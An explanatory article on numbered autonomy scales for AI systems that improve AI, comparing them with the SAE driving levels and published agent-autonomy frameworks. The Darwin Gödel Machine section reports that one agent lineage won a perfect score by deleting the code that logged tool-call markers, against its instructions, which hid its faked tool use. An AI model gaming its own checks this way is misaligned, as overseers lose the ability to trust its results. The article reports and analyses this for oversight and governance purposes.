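# Autonomy levels for AI systems that improve AI

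## What does a human do in a loop where AI improves AI?

Autonomy levels for AI systems that improve AI are numbered scales that rate how much of AI development a machine does without a person. They are modeled on the 0-to-5 scale for automated driving. Several groups have written such scales because AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. A language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and answers requests in text or code) may run an experiment on its successor, grade its successor's answers, or fix a fault in the software that trains it. People still do a good share of the work, and the scales are meant to show how much and which parts.

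The object they grade is an improvement loop: a repeated cycle in which people or machines propose changes to an AI system, test them and keep or drop them, and the next round starts from whatever they kept. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, a survey of such methods, write one round as three operations. Let $A_t$ stand for the whole system in round $t$, meaning the language model plus the tools, memory, instructions and program code around it. Then

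$$A_{t+1} = R(A_t, F(P(A_t)))$$

where $P$ produces a candidate version, $F$ tests it and returns it with feedback, and $R$ uses the current system and that feedback to settle what goes forward. Somebody also has to say what counts as better, which changes $P$ may try, and whether the result ever leaves the laboratory. That makes six human functions, jobs in the loop that a person may hold, share with a machine or hand over. What each of those amounts to differs from job to job.

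| Function | A person holds it | Person and machine share it | The machine has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | Names the goal and the measure of success | Gives a direction; the system picks the sub-goals | The system chooses which problems deserve work |
| Defining the search space (the changes the loop may try) | Lists what may change and what may not | The system asks for wider limits and a person agrees or refuses | The system redraws its own limits |
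| Proposing variants | Thinks up and writes each change | Sketches the change; the system writes it | The system thinks up and writes each change |
| Evaluating them | Tries out each variant | Chooses the test; a program runs it | The system writes the test as well |
| Selecting among them | Judges each variant | Writes the rule that decides; a program applies it | The system decides by a rule of its own |
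| Deploying the result | Approves each release | Automatic checks clear routine changes; a person takes the rest | Whatever passes goes live |

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop small enough to examine in detail. It starts with a coding agent, which is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, write code and run commands until it finishes a programming task. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite helps. Nobody can supply such proofs for real agents, so Zhang and colleagues use test results instead. They also borrow from Darwin the idea of keeping many lines of descent alive.

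People set the objective throughout. Zhang and colleagues picked two public sets of programming tasks and counted an agent as better if it solved a larger share of them. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from Python projects, with hidden tests that a fix must pass, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. They explicitly assume that an agent with a higher score is also better at rewriting itself, since that is a coding task too. The loop had no way to check this assumption. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) also deliberately leave the objective out of their classification in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. They record what a system improves and who checks the improvement, and they warn that neither shows whether the criterion is still the right one.

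Each agent could change its own Python code, which meant its tools, its instructions and the order in which it went about a task. Python can express any computation, but people set tight limits on the search. Zhang and colleagues froze the language models, so no agent could retrain the model it ran on. Because of their computing budget, they also kept agents from changing the archive (the store of past agents) and the rule for choosing parents from it. Every agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with strict time limits and little network access. Li, Li and Li (2026) analysed the published results without rerunning the system, and *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* describes the same division between people and machine. On their reading, people supplied the seed agent, its first tools, the archive procedure, the parent rule, the tests and the sandbox, and the machine supplied every successor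 after that.

The agent wrote the changes to its own code, but a separate model and human instructions shaped them. Before an agent modified itself, OpenAI's o1 read the agent's code and the log of a task the agent had failed. People had written a prompt instructing o1 to propose one general improvement, worded like an issue in a software project's issue list, and to avoid fixes that would suit only a single project. The agent then implemented the proposal. Zhou and colleagues classify this as joint updating, which seems fair. The changes were ordinary good engineering. One agent gained the ability to view a file by line range and replace a single string, where the original had overwritten whole files. Others made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

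The prompt also showed o1 the hidden tests for the failed task, so o1 could easily have written the answers into the agent. Zhang and colleagues checked logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of this. The best agent from each set of tasks also beat the starting agent on the other set, which an agent full of memorised answers would not do.

Evaluation was automatic, and no person looked at a new agent before it was scored. Each agent attempted 10 tasks to show that it could still edit code, then 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solved over 40% and ranked in the archive's top two attempted another 140.

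Selection had two parts, and the scores mattered less to one of them than a reader might expect. Any agent that ran and could still edit code went into the archive, good score or bad. The score came in afterwards, when a lottery picked the next parents. Each agent's weight in the draw was

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solved and $n$ is the number of working children it already had. An agent that solves half its tasks but has nine children gets a weight of 0.050. An agent that solves a fifth of them and has no children gets 0.047. So the loop kept going back to weak agents that it had hardly explored, and two of the ancestors of the final best agent scored below their own parents. People wrote all of this and then applied none of it by hand.

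A side experiment shows what can go wrong with that arrangement. The language model sometimes faked tool use by writing out a command and its results without running anything. Zhang and colleagues set the loop to fix this. Their program put special markers around every real tool call, so any markers in the model's own prose showed that it had faked one. One line of agents made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that logged the markers, although its instructions told it to leave them alone. The scoring rule could not detect this, so people had to. Hiding the checking code from the agents had made this kind of cheating rarer but had not stopped it.

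Zhang and colleagues put none of their agents to work on real software, but each agent became eligible to produce the next generation as soon as it entered the archive, without anyone's approval. This gap between internal use and outside deployment is larger at companies. Researchers often use a new model to advance their own work before the public gets it, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Counting only public release as deployment misses the use that matters most to an improvement loop.

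In the next round, the improved agents do the modifying. This is recursive self-improvement, in which the improved system helps produce the next improvement. Zhang and colleagues tested its effect over 80 rounds, and the best agent went from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. In a comparison run where the original agent did all the modifying, the best result was 39%, so 19 of the 30 points came without recursion. On the smaller Polyglot test, the best results were 38% with recursion and 28% without. Luck is an unlikely explanation for that gap, because three repeats of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

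### People inside the rounds

People at an AI company stay involved while the research runs, unlike in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where they set everything up and then stood back. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes engineers and researchers who choose the problems, set the goals, and direct and review the work, while the company's Claude models write most of the code (over 80% of what it merged in May 2026, by its own count) and run well-specified experiments. An automated reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs before they are merged. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. One firm can also run many loops at once and split the work differently in each. In one Anthropic project, staff chose an open problem in AI safety and wrote the scoring rubric, and a group of Claude agents then designed every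 experiment themselves, which is much closer to the Darwin Gödel Machine. This is a company's account of its own product, though its claim that people still choose the problems is not boastful.

Chen and colleagues name three of the arrangements by who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, automatic checks validate the changes, and people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, no person reviews anything. Nearly all the work in their survey is human-on-the-loop. Over its whole run, the Darwin Gödel Machine also fits this category, because Zhang and colleagues monitored the code changes and deployed nothing. But a single round looks closed, and they write that evaluation happened "without any human intervention".

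These terms cover checking but not the other jobs. A team could read every line of code a system writes and still let the system decide what to work on. Having a reviewer doesn't guarantee oversight either. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) defines oversight as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. By that definition, a person who approves changes faster than anyone could read them oversees the process in name only.

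### Autonomy, capability and speed

Autonomy concerns who does a job, capability is how well they do it, and speed is how long it takes. People often confuse them, partly because all three have tended to rise with each new model.

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that capability can change while autonomy stays the same. The full system scored 50% on SWE-bench, the version with a fixed modifier scored 39%, and a version that discarded the archive and always built on the latest agent scored 23%. People did the same jobs in all three runs, and the machine did the rest. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inside the finished agent, the score rose to 59.5%, again without changing anyone's job. Even the 50% was below the best commercial agents of the time, and Anthropic notes that models have since saturated the benchmark, but the division of labour is still as unusual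 as it was.

A high capability score doesn't show who is in charge of the loop. With each release, Anthropic gives its model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speedup of about 52 times, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach four times. The model far exceeded human performance at proposing variants, but people had fixed the goal and the measure of success in advance.

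Speed is the measure most likely to mislead about autonomy. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and $22,000, or roughly one new agent every four hours. More computers would shorten the run without changing the system's autonomy. Automating work doesn't always speed it up, either. Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed software developers down, and the experts at their workshop reached no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau as automation grows. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* sorts systems by how much they accelerate research labour, so a "3x AI" triples its pace. A 3x AI could be either a tool used by very busy engineers or a system that works alone. Chan and colleagues propose separate measures for the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress and the state of oversight, which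 seems right because any of them can change while the others don't.

### Why anyone wants a number

Without an agreed vocabulary, two companies can both report that AI "does most of the research" and mean quite different things. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, proposes a list of over sixty tasks in AI development, with a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates each one. The list is modelled on the database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI hopes companies could use the list when they document their models.

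Another is change over time. Forecasters who want to know how close AI is to doing AI research have mostly extended trends in things that are easy to count, such as computing power or the length of coding tasks that models complete. The share of research tasks that AI has taken over would be a more direct measure. Epoch AI says its ratings are quite subjective, so a trend line through them would have obvious problems, but it may still be more useful than a precise trend in computing power or task length.

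The highest-stakes use of autonomy levels is to attach duties to them. Toner and colleagues say it matters how automated AI research becomes because people understand and control less of it as automation increases, and have less time to react if progress speeds up. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments may have to decide what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement, and where to set regulatory thresholds. Google DeepMind already has something similar in its safety rules, with separate alert thresholds for automating machine-learning research and for accelerating it. FutureSearch (2026), which publishes forecasts, reports that the company lists both thresholds as not reached for its Gemini 4 Argon model.

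A threshold that triggers a duty must be defined more precisely than one used to track a trend, because someone will have a reason to dispute whether they have crossed it. FutureSearch had trouble with an imprecise definition when it forecast a different milestone in automated AI research. It gave one announcement a 43% chance of qualifying, and much of the doubt was over whether the system counted as "autonomous".

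## What do the driving levels define, and what carries over?

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016, defines the driving levels and uses the term "driving automation" instead of "autonomous." SAE, a worldwide association of engineers that writes technical standards, first issued J3016 in 2014. It largely adopted levels that a German federal highway institute had published the year before, and added the top level itself. The SAE committee objected to "autonomous" partly because some people use it only for Level 5, while some American state laws apply it to roughly Level 3 and above. The committee also pointed out that even the most advanced driving systems do not govern themselves, since they run on algorithms and obey their users' commands.

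The 2026 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, published in September, has plainer one-line descriptions of the levels and a warning that these are not the definitions. The levels are still based on the roles of the person and the driving system.

### The driving task

All six levels divide one job, which SAE International calls the dynamic driving task. It covers the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling to other road users. It leaves out decisions about whether, when and where to travel.

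Watching and responding count as a single part of the driving task, called "object and event detection and response". It includes noticing something in the lane, recognising it as a pedestrian, and braking. A Level 2 car steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but it cannot recognise every event, so the driver has to supervise by watching both the road and the system, and correcting the system without waiting for an alert.

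Fallback is the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for. A person may take over the driving. Otherwise, a person or the system has to bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop such as on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. Driving and fallback are separate abilities, and a system may have one without the other.

Those conditions are the operational design domain. They can include road types, weather, time of day, speed and place. One of the committee's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

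| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system (the system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who stands ready | Limited |
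| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The driving levels count only sustained automation. Automatic emergency braking steps in for a moment and doesn't change the driver's job, so a car with no other automation is at Level 0. Ordinary cruise control is also Level 0 because it does not respond to other traffic.

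### What changes at each boundary

At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat no longer has to monitor the driving, as they do at Level 2. They may look away from the road but must stay "receptive", able to notice an alert or an obvious fault and act on it. The committee illustrates the difference between monitoring and being receptive with a fire alarm, which a person can hear go off without having monitored it. At Level 4, the system also handles fallback, so the person becomes a passenger and may sleep.

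The person is a passenger at both Level 4 and Level 5, which differ only in their design domain. SAE International acknowledges that the division of roles and the operating conditions are independent, and that it combined them into one scale for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 therefore needs its design domain as well as its level number.

These boundaries don't measure skill. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on fixed courses behind physical barriers, while a Level 3 system that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs far better technology. The committee therefore calls its levels nominal, meaning that the numbers are names for different arrangements, not ranks. A Level 3 feature that can reach a safe stop on its own in most situations is still Level 3, because it sometimes relies on the person.

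A regulator who wants to ensure skill has to set a separate requirement. China did this with a mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 cars that takes effect in July 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that these systems must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human.

SAE International bases a system's level on the manufacturer's design intent, not on how people behave, and holds that no complete set of tests could establish the level. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts as the person standing ready to take over. A prototype intended for Level 4 is at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises every mile.

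### The same terms in an improvement loop

Most of these terms have a recognisable counterpart in an improvement loop, though each pair differs somewhere.

| Driving term | Nearest counterpart in the loop | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed control | Proposing variants | A car corrects its path continuously; a loop may spend hours on one variant |
| Watching the road and responding | Evaluating variants and selecting among them | A hazard on the road is usually visible; a variant's fault may surface many rounds later |
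| Fallback | Noticing a bad change or a broken test, and undoing the damage | A car is usually safe once it stops; a loop may also have to go back |
| Operational design domain | Search space and sandbox | Weather can take a car out of its domain; a loop can leave by its own changes |
| Dispatch (putting a driverless vehicle into service) | Starting a run, or deploying its result | A trip does not produce a new car |
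| Choice of destination | Setting the objective | A destination seldom depends on what the driver sees along the way |

The rule about sustained automation carries over fairly easily. A program that flags bugs in an engineer's code change is like a lane-departure warning. It may be very useful, but the engineer still does the whole job, so a loop with no other automation would stay at Level 0.

**The design domain.** The designers of both the airport shuttle and the Darwin Gödel Machine made a high degree of automation possible by simplifying the system's surroundings. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs in a sandbox and uses frozen language models. A claim that a system runs without human review therefore means little until its search space is known. Changing an agent's tools and instructions without review is a much smaller achievement than training a new model without review.

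The resemblance is weaker when it comes to enforcing limits. Under J3016, Level 3 and 4 features monitor their own limits and do not operate outside them. A car can do this because driving does not alter the software that checks the limits. A loop that edits its own code may edit the check, as one lineage of Darwin Gödel Machine agents did with the markers used to check their tool calls. Putting the language model and the archive out of the agents' reach was more reliable than telling them to leave the markers alone.

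The unlimited domain of Level 5 covers the roads and conditions in which a typically skilled person could reasonably drive an ordinary car, so a car that cannot drive in a white-out snowstorm can still qualify. The counterpart for AI research would be any change that a competent AI researcher could reasonably make. A car that could drive anywhere but stays inside the United States for legal or business reasons can also be Level 5. By the same reasoning, a company might forbid its system to touch the safety training of the next model and still call the system Level 5, because the limit came from policy and not from inability. That rule makes sense for describing a car's technology, but a scale of how much people still control should count the limits that people impose.

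**Fallback.** The Darwin Gödel Machine handled some failures by itself, since it kept broken agents out of its archive and could always build on an older one. For faults that the tests detected, this looks like Level 4. But when an agent removed the markers, the loop raised no alert and people had to notice the fault themselves, as a Level 2 driver does.

J3016 assigns levels by design intent, which would put Zhang and colleagues' loop at Level 4. They built it to run without human intervention, and a researcher who reads its logs could count as the test driver in a prototype. That seems the wrong way to classify a loop, because a developer could claim the higher level based on its intentions, even where only a person could have caught a fault.

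Level 3 is the hardest driving level to apply to AI systems that improve AI, because it depends on a timed handover. When a Level 3 car needs the person in the seat to take over, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds to give them time. This can work because the person already knows how to drive and can see most of the problem by looking up.

A loop that improves AI seldom needs a person to respond within seconds, because it can usually pause overnight and leave some computers idle. But after several hundred automatic changes, a reviewer may need days of reading to understand what the system has become. The mark of Level 4 is that a system reaches a minimal risk condition on its own. Read literally, that includes any loop that can pause safely and wait, so Level 4 becomes easy to claim. Pausing helps less when people already use the loop's output,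 since a faulty model in use inside the company does harm whether or not the loop is running.

China's new rules require Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, according to Qazinform's *China releases safety standards for autonomous vehicles*. This requirement might carry over to AI systems that improve AI better than the handover does. The equivalent would be a check on whether reviewers have the time and knowledge to judge the changes they approve. J3016 has no such requirement, because its levels describe the role a person should play, whether or not they play it.

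People can still help vehicles remotely at the top driving levels. A Level 4 vehicle that meets unannounced roadworks may ask a remote assistant, who gives it a new path. An assistant may also look through the cameras, see that an object in the lane is an empty bag, and tell the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle is still Level 4 because the system does all the driving and can stop safely if nobody answers. Remote assistance is common enough that AVSC (2026), an industry consortium for automated-vehicle safety, has published guidance on training and assessing assistants.

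An AI research system could likewise ask an engineer for advice and still qualify for a high autonomy level, provided it could stop safely without a reply. The driving levels do not measure how often a system asks for advice, though this would be useful to know.

### Who chooses the destination

SAE International divides driving into three kinds of effort, following the psychologist John Michon. Operational effort is the small, almost automatic correction of steering and speed. Tactical effort is manoeuvring, such as deciding when to overtake. Strategic effort is planning the trip: whether to go, when, where and by what route. The dynamic driving task includes only the operational and tactical kinds. Its definition excludes "selection of destinations and waypoints" at every level. In SAE's example of a Level 5 vehicle, the user enters a destination and the car drives there.

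If the driving levels carry over strictly, a loop could reach the top level while people still tell it what to improve. The system would propose, test and select changes anywhere a competent researcher could.

J3016 does not require a person to choose the destination. It doesn't grade that choice, so a Level 5 label doesn't show who made it. J3016 describes strategic decisions as "user-determined" even when software partly automates them, and it allows software to handle timing, routes and even destinations for a ride-hailing or delivery fleet without changing the fleet's level. The software must still serve purposes defined by a user, in this case the person or company that dispatches the vehicles, but that user may be far removed from individual trips. Likewise, the strict adaptation of these levels to AI that improves AI assumes that people set the purposes, but it doesn't measure how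 many of the choices beneath those purposes they have handed over.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people chose the purpose (a better coding agent) and the destination (a higher test score), but the model o1 decided which weakness an agent should fix next. That decision could be seen as picking a waypoint, which J3016 excludes from the driving task, or as planning a manoeuvre, which it includes. The distinction hardly matters on the road, because choosing a route is a small task that navigation software has done for years, and the driving is the same whichever route it picks. In research, deciding what to try next is a large part of the skill, and the results of one experiment often change what the next should aim at, so strategy is much harder to separate from tactics.

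A strict adaptation would leave two functions ungraded besides the objective. The manufacturer sets a feature's design domain, which corresponds to defining the search space. At Levels 3 to 5, a driver, dispatcher or other person or entity still checks that the vehicle is fit to operate and decides whether to engage the system, which is close to deploying the result. The driving levels could therefore grade only proposing, evaluating and selecting variants.

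There is a decent case for keeping the level so narrow. It would describe how the work gets done, and it would not change because a different person wrote the brief. A narrow level would also avoid putting the surrender of human direction at the top of what many readers will treat as a ranking, even though the committee calls the levels nominal. But two loops could both be at Level 5 when one works on a goal its staff chose and the other chooses its own goals. A government or a company's board would probably care more about that difference than about anything the level describes, so a strict adaptation needs a separate statement of who sets the objective.

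Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have adapted the driving levels to AI agents in general. Some scales for AI development include the choice of objectives in their top level. There may be good reasons to include it, but the driving standard is not a precedent for doing so.

### What a level can describe

J3016 assigns a level to a feature while it is in use. One car might have Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, all sharing much of the same hardware and software. With every feature switched off, the same car is at Level 0. SAE International therefore recommends against the phrase "autonomous vehicle", which treats the vehicle, rather than the driving, as the thing being automated. The feature and the vehicle effectively have the same level only when the vehicle is built solely for driverless operation.

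A language model is in much the same position as the shared hardware and software. Anthropic, for instance, divides the work with Claude quite differently in its everyday engineering than in the project where Claude agents designed the experiments. A level applies to a particular loop running with a particular search space, so calling Claude or Anthropic "Level 3" would be the same kind of mistake as calling a carmaker Level 3. The Darwin Gödel Machine can have a level as a whole because, like the driverless shuttle, it has only one way of operating.

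The levels are also descriptive, and J3016 imposes no requirements. The committee warns against concluding that a feature is "unsafe" or "non-compliant" because it falls short of Level 4. It calls the levels technical rather than legal, but lawmakers have attached legal consequences to them. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) explains that the driver is responsible at Level 2 and the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards. China's new rules will also give carmakers some legal responsibility at Levels 3 and 4, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*.

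Carmakers have responded by selling hands-free systems as "Level 2+", just below Level 3, and some Chinese advertising even used "L2.9". J3016 rules out such labels because fractional levels make it unclear what the driver does and what the system does. BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's update of the 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its Level 3 system from two models. Liability is only part of the reason, since these systems were also expensive, worked only in narrow conditions and attracted few buyers.

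AI companies could respond in a similar way if a legal duty applied once no person reviewed a loop's changes. A company could avoid the duty by naming a reviewer who doesn't actually review them. J3016's treatment of roles would even support the company's claim to have a reviewer, because J3016 still counts a person who neglects the road as the driver.

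## What do published levels of AI agent autonomy grade?

A car has one driver's seat, so J3016 can define each level by what the person in it has to do. An AI agent has no such fixed place for a person, so anyone who writes autonomy levels for agents has to choose whose part in the work to describe.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role of the user. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines six by the role of the AI. It is a Google DeepMind paper mainly about how to define artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the levels of driving automation and defines six by how much the system can do without direction from its "principal", usually a person or a group.

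| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user is... | Morris and colleagues: the AI is... | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: the system does alone... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no such level) | Absent; a person does everything | Nothing |
| 1 | An operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent | A tool for minor subtasks | A single task |
| 2 | A collaborator, who shares the planning and the work | A consultant, with a substantial role when a person calls on it | A range of tasks, while the principal stays ready to take control |
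| 3 | A consultant, who gives advice and preferences | A collaborator, on equal terms with the person | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions |
| 4 | An approver, who signs off on risky steps and clears blockages | An expert, which leads while a person guides it or does subtasks | All tasks in certain circumstances |
| 5 | An observer, who can read the logs and switch the agent off | An agent, fully autonomous | All tasks, without oversight |

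The shared vocabulary is misleading. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for a person whom the agent asks for advice at Level 3, while Morris and colleagues use it for an AI that waits at Level 2 until a person needs it.

The top levels also differ in substance. Feng and colleagues' L5 agent lets its user step in only through an emergency switch. Morris and colleagues expect a Level 5 system to identify when it should consult people. An agent that works alone for a week and then stops to ask about a risky step could therefore be Level 5 on Morris and colleagues' scale but L4 on Feng and colleagues'.

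None of the three scales reserves its top level for systems that set their own objectives. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place the ability to generate goals in a separate dimension, goal complexity, alongside efficacy (how much the system can affect its surroundings) and generality (how many kinds of task it can do). *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses an older scale that Bernard Zeigler proposed in 1990. A system achieves set objectives at the first level, adapts to changes in its environment at the second, and develops its own objectives at the third. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which worked without review towards a test score that people had chosen, fits L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale but gets no higher than Zeigler's second level.

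### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user. On this view the developer chooses the level, and a more capable agent need not have a higher one. For example, an agent that can only call a calculator might run unattended all day, while a much more capable agent might have to check with its user before every action.

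They illustrate this with an example in which only the user's role changes. The model, the tools (a browser, code execution and document writing), the computer and the request all stay the same. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out. The same five roles also fit one round of a loop that improves a coding agent, as the right-hand column shows.

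| Level | The report on generative AI | One round of an improvement loop |
|---|---|---|
| L1: Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes lines of code. | An engineer studies a failed task and decides what to change. The agent writes the code on request, and the engineer tests it and decides whether to keep it. |
| L2: Collaborator | They agree a plan. The agent reads reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data, and the user can take over at any point. | They divide the changes between them. The engineer can rewrite the agent's code by hand. |
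| L3: Consultant | The agent does most of the work but asks which literature to explore. The user can request changes but not take over. | The agent diagnoses the failure and writes and tests several versions. It asks whether a better score is worth a slower agent. |
| L4: Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a login, or a yes to the format of the report. | The agent also picks the best version, and asks for approval before adopting it. |
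| L5: Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. | The agent adopts the version and starts the next round. The engineer can read the log or stop the run. |

Morris and colleagues partly agree. They write that greater capability "unlocks" new ways of working with AI but doesn't determine which one people will use, and they expect people will sometimes want no AI, as when a learner driver practises in a car without automation. But they also match each autonomy level with the capability that would make it likely to succeed. For full autonomy, that means performing better than 99% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. Developers built highly autonomous systems before reaching that capability. By June 2025, Feng and colleagues had listed two L5 systems, including The AI Scientist, which was designed to automate research from start to finish.

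A developer can always make a strong agent ask permission, but letting a weak agent run alone makes sense only when the task is simple or mistakes have minor consequences. This is one reason the Darwin Gödel Machine could run without review in its sandbox.

Autonomy is hard to rate even when it is kept apart from other qualities. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Level 3 both to AlphaGo, a program that plays only the board game Go, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, which they rate far higher for generality. They put AlphaGo at Level 3 because people start and end its games and deal with technical faults. They put Waymo's driverless car at Level 4, even though it may ask for human help in unusual situations. People also started and stopped the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs, so it would be at Level 3 if treated like AlphaGo and at Level 4 if treated like Waymo.

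### Autonomy certificates

If the level is a choice, a developer can commit to it. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, tools and instructions in a given environment. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, with an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

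Regulators and companies could also use certificates to decide where to focus their checks. Safety rules at AI companies often depend on whether a system can complete a dangerous task autonomously. Feng and colleagues object that this can exaggerate small differences. An agent that needs its user to click "approve" once while earning money would fail the test of autonomy, but it's about as risky as an agent that can earn money alone.

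Certificates would be awkward for AI that improves AI. A new tool or environment invalidates the certificate, and the developer must repeat the procedure, perhaps faster if the change is small. The Darwin Gödel Machine was designed to change its agents' tools, and it produced new agents several times a day. A certificate would make more sense if it covered the loop and its search space, so that it lapsed only when someone widened the limits.

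*Soei* (2026), a proposal for supervising teams of coding agents, bases autonomy on results instead. Its five levels run from an agent that only suggests code to one that merges and deploys changes within a policy that a person sets. An agent earns a level for one class of task by reaching required scores, and loses it automatically if later results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. This copes better with constant change, but it depends on scores that have not been gamed, and the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that deleted its own markers had a perfect score at the time.

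### Several people, several roles

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. This works when someone asks an agent for a report on generative AI, because the same person requests the report, answers the agent's questions and reads the result. At an AI company, different people may do these jobs.

Suppose a research lead asks an agent to raise a coding model's test score. She chooses the test, sets the limits of the search and goes back to her other work. The agent proposes changes and tests them, but a reviewer has to read the code and approve each change before the agent can keep it. Later, a release manager decides whether the rest of the company should get the improved model. He runs that process himself and uses the agent only to collect figures.

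The lead is an observer (L5), the reviewer an approver (L4) and the release manager an operator (L1). Only the lead made the request, so on a strict reading the loop is at L5, even though a person reads every change. Rating the loop by its most involved person gives L1, because of the release manager, who had no part in the research. Averaging gives about L3, which is not the level of any of the three people. If the company then dismissed the reviewer, the strict reading would still give L5.

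*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng and colleagues' levels to classify by risk the agents that companies build for their own use, and it sets stricter controls at higher levels. A company that rated its loops by the requester alone would apply the same controls to a loop with a diligent reviewer as to a loop with no reviewer.

A loop also rarely has a new human request in every round. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI, which makes sense when agents pass work to one another. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 wrote the proposal that the coding agent carried out, so o1 could reasonably count as the user. But then two agents that consulted each other at every step would rate L2 or L3 with no person involved.

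Similar problems have come up with ordinary products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents and often had to give a range. Business platforms were the clearest case. An employee who builds an agent on one of them configures its triggers and actions by hand, with the AI at L1 or L2. Once in service, the agent may work at L3 to L5, and a new email or a database change sets it off without anyone making a request. The person who configured the agent may not be the one affected by its decisions. HubSpot's agent builder, for example, runs from L1 to L3 during design and reaches L5 in use.

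Other scales have the same problem. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) assigns higher levels as users give less input and as developers write less of the code, but users and developers are different people, and one group may do less while the other does not. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow the principal to be a set of humans, so the lead, the reviewer and the release manager can count as one principal. This settles who the principal is but doesn't show which of those people still make decisions, which is one reason to consider grading each human function separately.

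### Reading a level from scores or from design

Much of the evidence about agents comes from capability benchmarks, which score agents on standard sets of tasks. Feng and colleagues argue that these scores alone can't establish autonomy, because a developer can change the user's role without changing the agent's ability. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) similarly criticize a leaderboard that combines nine benchmarks. They say the benchmarks measure specific abilities, such as solving competitive programming problems, rather than the qualities that make something an agent.

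Some scales include capability in their levels. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) requires an agent to have the abilities for a level in every area of research, so one that reaches Level 3 in experiments but Level 2 in reasoning is at Level 2. If its reasoning improved, it would move up even if the scientists kept working with it the same way.

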